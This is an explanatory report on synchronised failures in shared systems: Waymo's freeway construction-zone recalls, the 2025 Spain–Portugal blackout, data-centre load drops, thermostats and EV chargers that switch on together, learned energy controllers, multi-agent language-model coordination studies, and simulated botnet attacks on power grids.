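| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Waymo's safety committee began its review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving, then measures to keep cars away from planned closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits on freeway driving, a recall of 3,871 cars, a software update from 16 to 29 June |
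| From 1 October | 11, three of them on one day | Changed limits on where cars could drive on 6 November, a California ban on 11 November, a new recall on 19 November |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with NHTSA for the first recall, describes at least two kinds of error in the first 13 incidents. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs announcing a closed ramp and drove past them. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to a driving system that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It estimated that all 3,871 cars had the defect.

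Passenger Elliot Slade described one of the May rides in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said that as lanes merged ahead of the construction zone, his car sped up among the signs, and police chased it until it left the highway for a residential area.

Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but each misjudges the scene independently. If a confusing row of cones misleads one driver in 100, the chance that it misleads seven out of seven is 1 in 100 trillion. Seven copies of one driving system will interpret the same cones almost identically, so if the first car goes wrong, the others probably will too. Waymo's filing doesn't show whether the seven cars in May encountered the same cones or different layouts.

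Waymo wrote that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Its cars were still off Bay Area freeways on 30 July, when Barmann expected them back within days (*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

The autumn incidents are harder to date. Waymo told NHTSA that three cars entered lanes closed off with cones on 9 November, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave 5 November as the date three cars entered a construction zone. These may be two events, or one event with a wrong date in one account. The date matters because Waymo changed its limits on freeway driving on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes,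 and an incident on 9 November would mean the new limits failed within three days.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesperson said the incursions had recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The ban will last until Waymo proves that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

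Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day and continued testing there with trained staff behind the wheel. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. The ban was much narrower than China's freeze because it applied only to one company and to the kind of road where the fault had appeared.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed. It reported no related collisions or injuries.

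The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May in which a car obeyed an officer's signals and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### One update for every car

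A shared driving system also lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo owns all the cars in the June recall, so it didn't have to notify owners or schedule appointments. The new software reached all 3,871 affected cars in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be inside one.

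Restrictions can take effect even faster than new software. Waymo's committee limited freeway driving the day after the seven incidents in May. In the flooded-road recall, every affected car already had an interim remedy when Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

But an incomplete correction also reaches every car. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the engineer Philip Koopman counts the construction zones as the third problem that Waymo failed to solve with a quick fix. He points out that the company had already changed its operations after the April incidents, and seven more followed in May. The April changes kept cars away from planned closures but did not help them recognise construction sites missing from the map. The June update did address recognition, but 11 more incidents followed, starting in October.

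In a second example, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights were off. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and updated its cars in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations came after it, The Straits Times reported.

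These counts show that delivering an update to every car is much easier than making sure it covers every version of the problem. They do not prove that the updates had no effect, because a growing fleet passes more closed lanes and school buses. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many of each the cars passed before and after each update.

### Different software and different links

The classic remedy for common-cause failure is diversity, or giving devices different parts so that one fault cannot affect them all. Suppose the company in the earlier example runs 50 cars on one driving system and server and 50 on another, and each half has a shared failure once in 100,000 hours. One half or the other then stops about once in 50,000 hours, twice as often as before, but each failure stops only 50 cars.

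If the two halves are independent, both stop in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If a tenth of the failures that stop one half also stop the other, perhaps because both use the same map or mobile network, the entire fleet stops once in a million hours. That is ten times better than with a single system, but 10,000 times worse than with independent halves.

Independence is hard to achieve with learned models. Two driving systems trained on similar footage might misread the same cones, just as the language models shared wrong answers. Two teams can also make the same mistake because they work from the same incomplete list of situations.

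Diversity is expensive as well. The company must develop and test two systems and make every correction twice. Each system gathers only half the driving experience, so it takes about twice as long to encounter a rare situation. If every car runs both systems, it also needs a rule for when they disagree. If the car stops whenever either system raises an alarm, and each raises a false alarm once per 1,000 hours, it stops needlessly about once every 500 hours, twice as often as with one system, which leaves more stationary cars on the road.

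A second mobile connection costs far less than a second driving system. It protects a car when one phone network fails, but not when both connections lead to the same broken server. The published account of the Wuhan stoppage places the fault between the cars and the cloud platform but doesn't specify which end failed, so it is unclear whether a second network would have kept the cars moving. In either case, it would help if cars could leave the road and park without a connection.

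Companies can also get some of the benefit of diversity by spreading out their updates. Between 16 and 29 June, some of Waymo's cars had the new software and others still had the old version. If the new version had contained a serious fault, the company could have discovered it in the first cars and spared the rest. Spreading out updates leaves the old fault in the last cars for longer, which is acceptable if they stay off the freeway until they are updated.

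Another inexpensive measure is a check that uses different information from the driving system. For example, a hand-written rule could block any lane that the road authority lists as closed, regardless of whether the car's cameras and learned models detect the cones. The rule would be only as reliable as the list, and a crew that closes a lane at short notice after a crash may put out cones before anyone updates the list.

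## Spain and Portugal, 2025: automatic disconnections that blacked out a grid

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in Spain. Solar plants, wind farms and transformers had disconnected automatically because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants still connected. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, it was the first blackout of this kind in Europe. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators.

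The equipment followed fixed protection settings, not learned models. Investigators found no cyberattack, unlike in the later sabotage of Polish wind and solar farms. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said the panel's first report contained no sign of one, according to The Sun Malaysia. The failure cascaded from plant to plant through the voltage of the grid they shared, and no single fault reached them all.

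### Voltage, reactive power and protection

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main transmission lines are built for about 400 kilovolts (kV), and the usual European operating range is 380 to 420 kV. Voltages above that range can damage insulation and electronics.

In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little current supply it, so voltage tends to rise on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand. Generators can absorb the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose.

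An overvoltage relay measures the voltage at a power plant and opens a switch if the voltage stays above a threshold for longer than a set delay. Some relays have no delay. Opening the switch disconnects the plant from the grid to protect its equipment, but the relay does not account for the effect on other plants.

### From oscillations to collapse

Power flows in the Iberian grid began to swing half an hour before the blackout. Between 12:03 and 12:08 they rose and fell about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this swing to a converter, the electronics that link a plant to the grid. A slower swing from 12:19 to 12:22 involved much of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but the lines then carried less current, and the voltage rose.

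Grid operators' calculations on the morning of the blackout had shown the system could survive the loss of any single component. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting, the reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption.

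| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| About the same time | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | about 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect solar plants | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
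| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects | |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete | |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so their disconnection pushed the voltage up more than all the output reductions of the previous minute. The next disconnection came 19 seconds later, and a third followed within about a second. Together, the three removed 2,010 MW. Power Magazine's total of more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds includes the earlier reductions because it counts from 12:32:00.

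Both countries have automatic schemes that disconnect customers when generation runs short. The schemes worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because they were built to handle a shortage of power and not excess voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

The exact order of events in the last seconds before the blackout is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that not all records came from accurately synchronised clocks. Some plant owners had no fault records, so the panel could not establish why their plants disconnected.

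### How far a cascade spreads

An example shows when a cascade continues and when it stops. Suppose ten plants share a grid, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kV. The first plant's disconnection threshold is 435 kV, and the others' thresholds are evenly spaced above that. The voltage reaches 435 kV, and the first plant disconnects.

| Plants disconnected | Voltage | Next threshold if 0.8 kV apart | Next threshold if 1.5 kV apart |
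|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 436 kV | 435.8 kV, so the next plant disconnects | 436.5 kV, so the cascade stops |
| 2 | 437 kV | 436.6 kV, so the next plant disconnects | |
| 5 | 440 kV | 439.0 kV, so the next plant disconnects | |
| 9 | 444 kV | 442.2 kV, so the last plant disconnects | |

With thresholds 0.8 kV apart, the first disconnection takes out all ten plants. With thresholds 1.5 kV apart, it takes out one.

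A cascade becomes harder to stop as it grows. After the first plant disconnects, a gap of just over 1 kV between its threshold and the next plant's is enough to stop the cascade. After the fifth disconnects, the voltage is 1.8 kV above that plant's threshold, so the gap to the sixth plant's threshold must be more than 1.8 kV.

Besides spreading out the thresholds, another remedy is for plants to absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. Suppose this response from the remaining plants reduces each 1 kV rise by 0.3 kV. The first disconnection then raises the voltage only to 435.7 kV, so the second plant stays connected even with thresholds 0.8 kV apart. This works only if the plants respond before the second plant's relay acts.

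Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, simulated such a response on four model grids. In one test, a large customer disconnected and the voltage rose at a plant whose relay disconnects it after 0.16 seconds of high voltage. Without a response, that plant disconnected, followed by nine others. When plants absorbed another 48 MVAr of reactive power, the voltage fell enough to reset the relay after 0.13 seconds, and no plant disconnected.

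Longer delays also helped. When relays waited one second, the voltage fell back without any response in 255 of the 549 cases in which a plant was at risk. But waiting exposes the plant's equipment to high voltage for longer. The results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage falls below the threshold, while some real relays reset only after a further drop.

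### Plants that disconnected too early

Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, under which the plants should have stayed connected. Some relays acted without the delay that lets a brief voltage spike pass, and measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid.

A plant's relay can measure an excessive voltage while the voltage on the transmission line is acceptable, because a transformer stands between them. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the 400 kV line was only 417.9 kV. A transformer that converts 400 kV to 232 kV on the plant's side would convert 417.9 kV to 242.4 kV, which is just over a limit set 10% above 220 kV. Operators who watch only the transmission line would not see that the plant's voltage is too high.

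Other plants could legally disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. If the grid had kept to the European maximum of 420 kV, plants with the 435 kV limit would have had a margin of 15 kV, or fifteen disconnections in the example above.

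Rooftop solar systems added to the problem. Data from two inverter makers show that many of these systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose, and local grid operators could not see this. Houses whose panels had stopped supplying power drew it from the grid instead, which partly explains why net demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW.

### Voltage control that came too late

The panel found that several weaknesses combined to cause the blackout, and that ineffective voltage control was the most important. Most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Several conventional plants, which were required to help control voltage, met their reactive-power target in less than 75% of the samples taken that morning. pv magazine mistakenly reported that plants supplied less than 75% of the required output, but the figure measures how often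 they met the target.

The shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only automatic control could have limited the voltage.

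Albustami and colleagues assume in their simulations that switching a reactor by hand takes 30 seconds. At that speed, an operator who reacted the instant the Granada transformer disconnected would have finished at 12:33:27, eight seconds after Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

Operators performed more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. EPRI warns that so many actions can make it harder for operators to keep track of the state of the grid.

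Another simulation by Albustami and Taha supports the panel's view that several weaknesses had to coincide. They built an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes and included plants that matched the first ones to disconnect in Spain. In the first version, at most four plants disconnected, and the grid survived all 57 runs. They reproduced the Spanish cascade only after changing several conditions together, including more renewable plants at fixed power factor, fewer conventional generators and lower exports.

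### The dispute over renewables

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The government and some experts rejected the connection. Cortinas said that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple*.

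A lack of inertia is a poor explanation for the blackout, though a common one. Conventional plants provide inertia because their heavy rotating generators resist sudden changes in the grid's frequency, and solar cells have no rotating parts. But the panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission operator, also reported that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends.

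The argument about voltage is stronger, because renewable plants did make the rise worse, though this was due to how they were set up rather than their source of energy. Their inverters can regulate voltage, and the Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy organisation, notes that other grids with a large share of renewables already use them this way. Spain planned to require this later in 2025. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, adds that the grid operator had already identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve the change.

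The role of the conventional plants is also disputed. EPRI found that the number scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish electricity companies, paid for its review and supplied data, and they benefit if the blame falls on Red Eléctrica's schedule rather than the plants' performance. Red Eléctrica maintained that the connected plants were sufficient. Both sides may be partly right, since there were few plants and several missed their targets.

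The location of power plants may have mattered too. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) cites the engineer Janusz Bialek, who points out that the south had most of the renewable generation but few conventional plants. Under the rules of the time, replacing a conventional plant with a solar farm removed voltage control from the area. This is a good reason to change the rules before adding more solar farms, but it doesn't show that a grid with many of them must be unstable.

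### What the panel recommended

The panel's main recommendation is for all generators, including solar and wind plants, to regulate voltage wherever possible. It also wants automatic switching of shunt reactors and a 420 kV voltage limit in Spain, as in the rest of Europe. Operators should be able to see in real time how much reactive power they have in reserve.

Other recommendations concern the disconnections. Grid operators should check plants' protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before the same fault contributes to a blackout. Small solar systems should be able to stay connected when voltage is briefly high. Emergency schemes should respond to fast voltage changes as well as power shortages.

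These recommendations are voluntary. Before they appeared, the Spanish government had already fast-tracked long-delayed regulation and an investment plan for the grid, according to *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain* (Batlle, Barruso and colleagues, 2025). But Congress rejected a further proposal to make the system more resilient.

### Data centres in northern Virginia

Large consumers can disconnect together as well. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in the eastern United States. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second. Data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW switched to backup power, according to *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC),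 which sets reliability standards for the grid.

Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until a person switched them back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and stayed off for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, reports about 60 separate connection points, none larger than 85 MW.

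This was a synchronised response, like heaters that all switch on when a cheap tariff begins. The data centres all reacted to the same dips, and none had to push another past its limit. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal because the lines carried less power, but operators lowered it and the grid kept running.

NERC's timings suggest two inexpensive remedies. No more than four dips occurred in any one minute, so a counting rule set to five would not have triggered. The utility could also have waited more than a minute before its next attempts to restore the line, so that the count started again. NERC advised utilities to consider such loads when they set up automatic reconnection.

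The problem has since grown. The American Public Power Association puts a similar event on 17 February 2025 at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer, cited in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*, puts it at 1,800 MW. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW switched to backup power after a single line fault. Wharton (2026) told the operating committee of PJM, the region's grid operator, that this was the largest such event PJM had experienced (*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

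The 2026 loss was almost twice as large as Spain's three main disconnections combined, but PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within its permitted range in nine minutes. PJM's grid was serving about 100,000 MW at the time, four times as much as Spain's before the blackout, and the first disconnections did not set off a cascade.

The North American standard PRC-029 requires solar and wind plants to stay connected for set times during abnormal voltage, including one second when voltage is more than 10% above nominal. These requirements apply to the voltage on the grid side of the plant's main transformer. Albustami and colleagues point out that the voltage on the other side can therefore reach a relay's threshold while the grid voltage is still in the range where the plant must stay connected.

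In its January 2025 review, NERC advised grid operators to require models of how large loads such as data centres respond to disturbances, and to limit how quickly those loads may return to the grid. NERC left open whether large loads should have to register with it and whether its standards should change. After the July 2026 event, PJM began to evaluate changes to its connection requirements, including how well data centres and cryptocurrency mines must stay connected through brief disturbances.

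## Thermostats and car chargers that switch on together

No local electricity grid could supply all its customers at full power at once, and normally it doesn't have to. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) models a rural German network in which one transformer serves 92 homes and seven small businesses. The transformer can carry 250 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 250 kW), or about 2.5 kW per customer. That is less than a single electric oven draws, but it is enough because people cook, wash and heat at different times.

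That spread disappears when devices respond at the same time. The data centres in Virginia did so because they reacted to the same voltage dips, while household devices more often do so because they share a clock, a price or an algorithm.

### Smart thermostats in New York State

Many smart thermostats turn the heating down at night and up again before the residents wake. In 2022, Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied how this affects electricity demand on winter mornings. They used data that owners had volunteered from Ecobee thermostats in more than 2,200 homes in New York State, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*.

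Utility Dive reported that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than earlier estimates, because those had left out the burst of heating that follows a cool night. The 40% is the difference between two estimates, not an increase that a grid operator measured. People who donate their data may also heat their homes differently from their neighbours. Zhang said the problem had not arrived yet because few homes had heat pumps, but New York's grid operator expects demand to peak in winter from the mid-2030s.

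Devices can switch on together without any learning. A shared default time, such as 6 am, is enough if most owners leave it unchanged. About 40% of American homes had a smart thermostat in 2021.

Zhang considers it easy to keep devices from switching on at the same moment. Cornell's graduate housing, for example, has many heat pumps on one small network, and they start after a random delay. But a delay of minutes does little to reduce demand over the hours of heavy heating on a cold morning, when solar panels produce almost nothing, so he recommends much better insulation.

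Grid companies can also synchronize thermostats when they use them to help the grid. For example, a company might tell thousands of air conditioners to accept a slightly higher temperature for an hour. In *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) point out that such a command lines up the units' on/off cycles, so total demand starts to swing. They designed a rule that each unit can follow without messages or central management. They proved that it spreads out the cycles of identical units again, and in simulations it also damped the swings when the units differed.

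Later simulations found similar side effects. In *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022), homes that each planned their heating around the price flattened the morning and evening peaks but created new ones just before them. When the homes coordinated, the two peaks fell by 26% and 28%. Canadian programmes already adjust customers' thermostats to reduce peaks, according to *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage* (2026), but the heaters have to catch up afterwards. Hein and colleagues cite a simulation by Tomaselli and colleagues in which restricting heat pumps sometimes made an overload worse for this reason.

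### Britain's random delay for car chargers

Suppose 100,000 car chargers of 7 kW each start at midnight, when a cheap tariff begins. Demand jumps by 700 MW. If each charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by a little over 1 MW each second (700 ÷ 600), which gives power stations time to increase their output. The chargers' demand still peaks at 700 MW after ten minutes, unless some cars are already full by then.

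Britain made such a delay compulsory in *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which came into force in England, Wales and Scotland on 30 June 2022. As originally worded, the regulations require a charger to wait by default for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. The charger must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over a communications network.

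The delay does not apply in three cases:

- The owner or another user has overridden it, for instance because they need the car soon.
- An equivalent random delay has already applied to the same start or change.
- The charger is providing "response" services, in which it changes its power to help balance the grid and a delay would defeat the purpose.

OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, can respond to violations with compliance notices or civil penalties.

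The regulations also let chargers come with default charging hours and define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. Moving charging out of the evening peak could lead many cars to start together at 10 pm, and the random delay softens the resulting jump in demand.

Protecting a local transformer, though, requires spreading the start times over hours, not ten minutes. In the German model, a typical commute uses 9 kWh, which an 11 kW charger replaces in a little over 50 minutes. If 30 cars start within ten minutes of one another, all 30 charge together for at least 40 minutes and draw 330 kW from a transformer built for 250 kW.

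### A cheap hour that every home chooses

Hein and colleagues used simulations to compare several ways of running the same cars and heat pumps in that network. About 30% of the customers had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. The cost-minimising devices calculated the cheapest schedule from known prices, and none of the devices learned from experience.

| How the cars and heat pumps run in a winter week | Peak load on the transformer | Hours of overload |
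|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 37.9% | 0 |
| Each car starts at its own random time between 2 and 10 pm | 78.5% | 0 |
| Every car starts at 6 pm, or on arrival if later | 137.6% | 4.25 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253.2% | 7 |
| One program minimises total cost within the transformer's limit | 102.4% | 12.75 |
| One program minimises the peak | 37.9% | 0 |

Devices that each minimised their own cost loaded the transformer more than three times as heavily as cars that started charging at random times. A cost-minimising device runs at full power in the cheapest quarter-hour, even if the next cheapest costs almost the same. The ranking of prices is the same for every device, so they all run in the same quarter-hours. Thirty chargers of 11 kW and thirty heat pumps of 8 kW then draw 570 kW, which is more than twice the transformer's rating even without other household loads.

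The price came from the German wholesale market, so it did not reflect the load on a single village transformer. Adding a time-varying grid fee did not help much. In 99 of 104 weeks, the peak occurred during the hours with the reduced fee and was still at least 90% as high. Making the heat pumps differ lowered the winter peak by only 1–3%, because they still followed the same price.

The model deliberately assumes severe conditions, in which heat pumps are oversized, every flexible device optimises, and each has the week's prices in advance. Hein and colleagues also cite a study by Panda and colleagues of more than 1,200 public charging points in the Netherlands, in which charging at the cheapest times raised the peak by at most 16%. So the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Even in the German model, simple 6 pm charging produced a higher peak than cost minimisation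 in 16 of 52 summer weeks, mostly when power was cheapest around midday and many cars were away.

### Devices that learn when power is cheap

A learned controller can find the hours when electricity is cheap without being given a price schedule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, such as a higher score for a lower bill, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many such programs learn at the same time, and each one's actions affect the results the others learn from.

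When many devices act together, they can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a battery controller learns from last year's records that power is cheap at midday and expensive in the evening, so it charges at midday and sells in the evening. If the neighbours' batteries do the same, their charging raises the midday price and their selling lowers the evening price, so the difference between the two becomes smaller than it was in the records.

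*PowerMarketJax* (2026) simulates a market of 1,200 homes with solar panels and batteries. If one home charges from 11 am to 3 pm and sells from 6 to 10 pm, it gains about €1.13 a day. The gain shrinks as other homes copy the schedule, and it becomes a loss once about 210 to 240 homes, about a fifth of the total, follow it.

If each home's gain fell in a straight line to zero at 225 homes, the homes on the schedule would earn the most in total, roughly €63 a day, when there were about 112 of them. The next home would still gain 56 cents a day by joining, so homes would keep joining until the gain reached zero at 225.

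The programs that learned in this market did not all charge and sell during the same hours. Two of the four learning methods learned to charge at midday and sell in the evening, while the other two sold the energy they started with and then kept the batteries almost empty. The most profitable method cut the average household's daily cost from €1.20 to between €0.69 and €0.77. Learning can thus help when the price reacts to what the learners do during training, which does not happen when a controller trains on old prices.

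Even a price that rises with demand may not stop households from running appliances at the same time. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives an example with invented prices. Two households each want to run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours from the same time, which would cost them $500 each. If one starts an hour later, both save $25 on electricity, but the one that waits suffers $30 worth of inconvenience. If one waited the full ten hours, their joint cost, including inconvenience, would fall from $1,000 to $800, but neither has a reason to be the one who waits.

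Perera and colleagues also simulated households whose controllers each used reinforcement learning to lower their own costs. With six households, the highest cost over 130 test days was more than double the highest under the best central schedule. This compares only the worst days, so it is weak evidence about average ones.

The proposed remedy is to reward a controller for shifting when its appliance runs if its own costs and everyone's costs are both below average. The controllers need only total demand and prices for this, so households don't have to reveal their habits. In the analysis, a household that adopts the remedy alone is no worse off, but under some conditions households that don't adopt it benefit more.

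Engineers can also train the devices to account for the local limit. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) simulates chargers behind a transformer that can serve only some of them at once. When too many cars choose the same time, the simulation disconnects the excess at random, and a disconnected charger earns no reward for that period. A charger can therefore learn to avoid crowded times as well as expensive ones, without exchanging messages. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) sets a shared limit on grid use for a simulated district of buildings with batteries. The limit applies to average use, so a short peak could still overload a transformer.

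Randomness can also help learned systems, provided each agent gets its own random number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine software agents chose between two resources and could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents chose one and at least two chose the other. Showing all nine the same random number gave them no basis for choosing differently. When each saw a different number, the overall share choosing each resource barely changed, but the choices within groups became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. Random delays for car chargers also depend on each charger drawing its own number. If they all drew the same one, they would still start together, only later.

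### One agent for each user, or one for all

The central programs in the German table avoided the crowding because they planned for every home at once. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a similar comparison with software agents built on language models. The agents controlled no physical devices, but their users competed for a shared resource, as neighbours who share a transformer do.

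In one of four settings, between four and sixteen researchers needed computing jobs done overnight on a budget too small for all the jobs. Either one agent served all the researchers, or each researcher had a separate agent. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in all three arrangements, but the arrangements ranked in the same order.

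The causes only partly resemble those in home energy. Many agents did nothing, rather than all acting at once. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, 66% acted at some point in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Messages did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, though agents could still see one another's notes and bookings.

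Adding a leader closed much of the gap between teams and a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. In another setting, agents often placed a group order before reading a request from another user's agent. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

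A charger could make a comparable check by reading the transformer's load before it starts charging. It would still need a random delay, because 30 chargers that read a low load at midnight would all start at once. A central planner avoids simultaneous starts but is a single point of failure, like the cloud connection suspected in Wuhan.

### Appliances that an attacker switches on

An attacker could synchronize devices deliberately. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who had taken over many internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switched them on together. They based the idea on Mirai, a network of about 600,000 hijacked devices that flooded internet servers with traffic.

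When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, the generators disconnect to protect themselves. On a small model of the western American grid, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator. Because the model was much smaller than the real grid, an attacker could cause that jump by switching on only 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kW each, or 90 MW. On a model of Poland's grid in the summer of 2008, a 1% increase in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand.

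*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) simulated the same attacks on a detailed model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes and found no general blackout.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | about 822,000 | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 Hz, and no protection has to act |
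| 10% increase | over 8 million | The grid automatically disconnects 5% of demand, and the frequency stops falling |
| 30% increase | about 24 million | Three rounds of disconnections, up to 25% of demand, stop the fall |
| 30% decrease | about 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency returns close to 60 Hz |

The two studies differ mainly in how they model protection. The 2018 frequency simulations left out that real grids disconnect some customers before the frequency falls far enough to disconnect generators. The Polish simulation also removed a line as soon as it was overloaded, whereas real lines can carry a moderate overload for a while.

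Huang and colleagues also doubt the Polish result because they concluded that the model grid could not survive the loss of its largest single component. Real grids must be able to, so they keep power in reserve. Texas holds at least 2,700 MW, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW, the same as the 100,000 chargers would draw.

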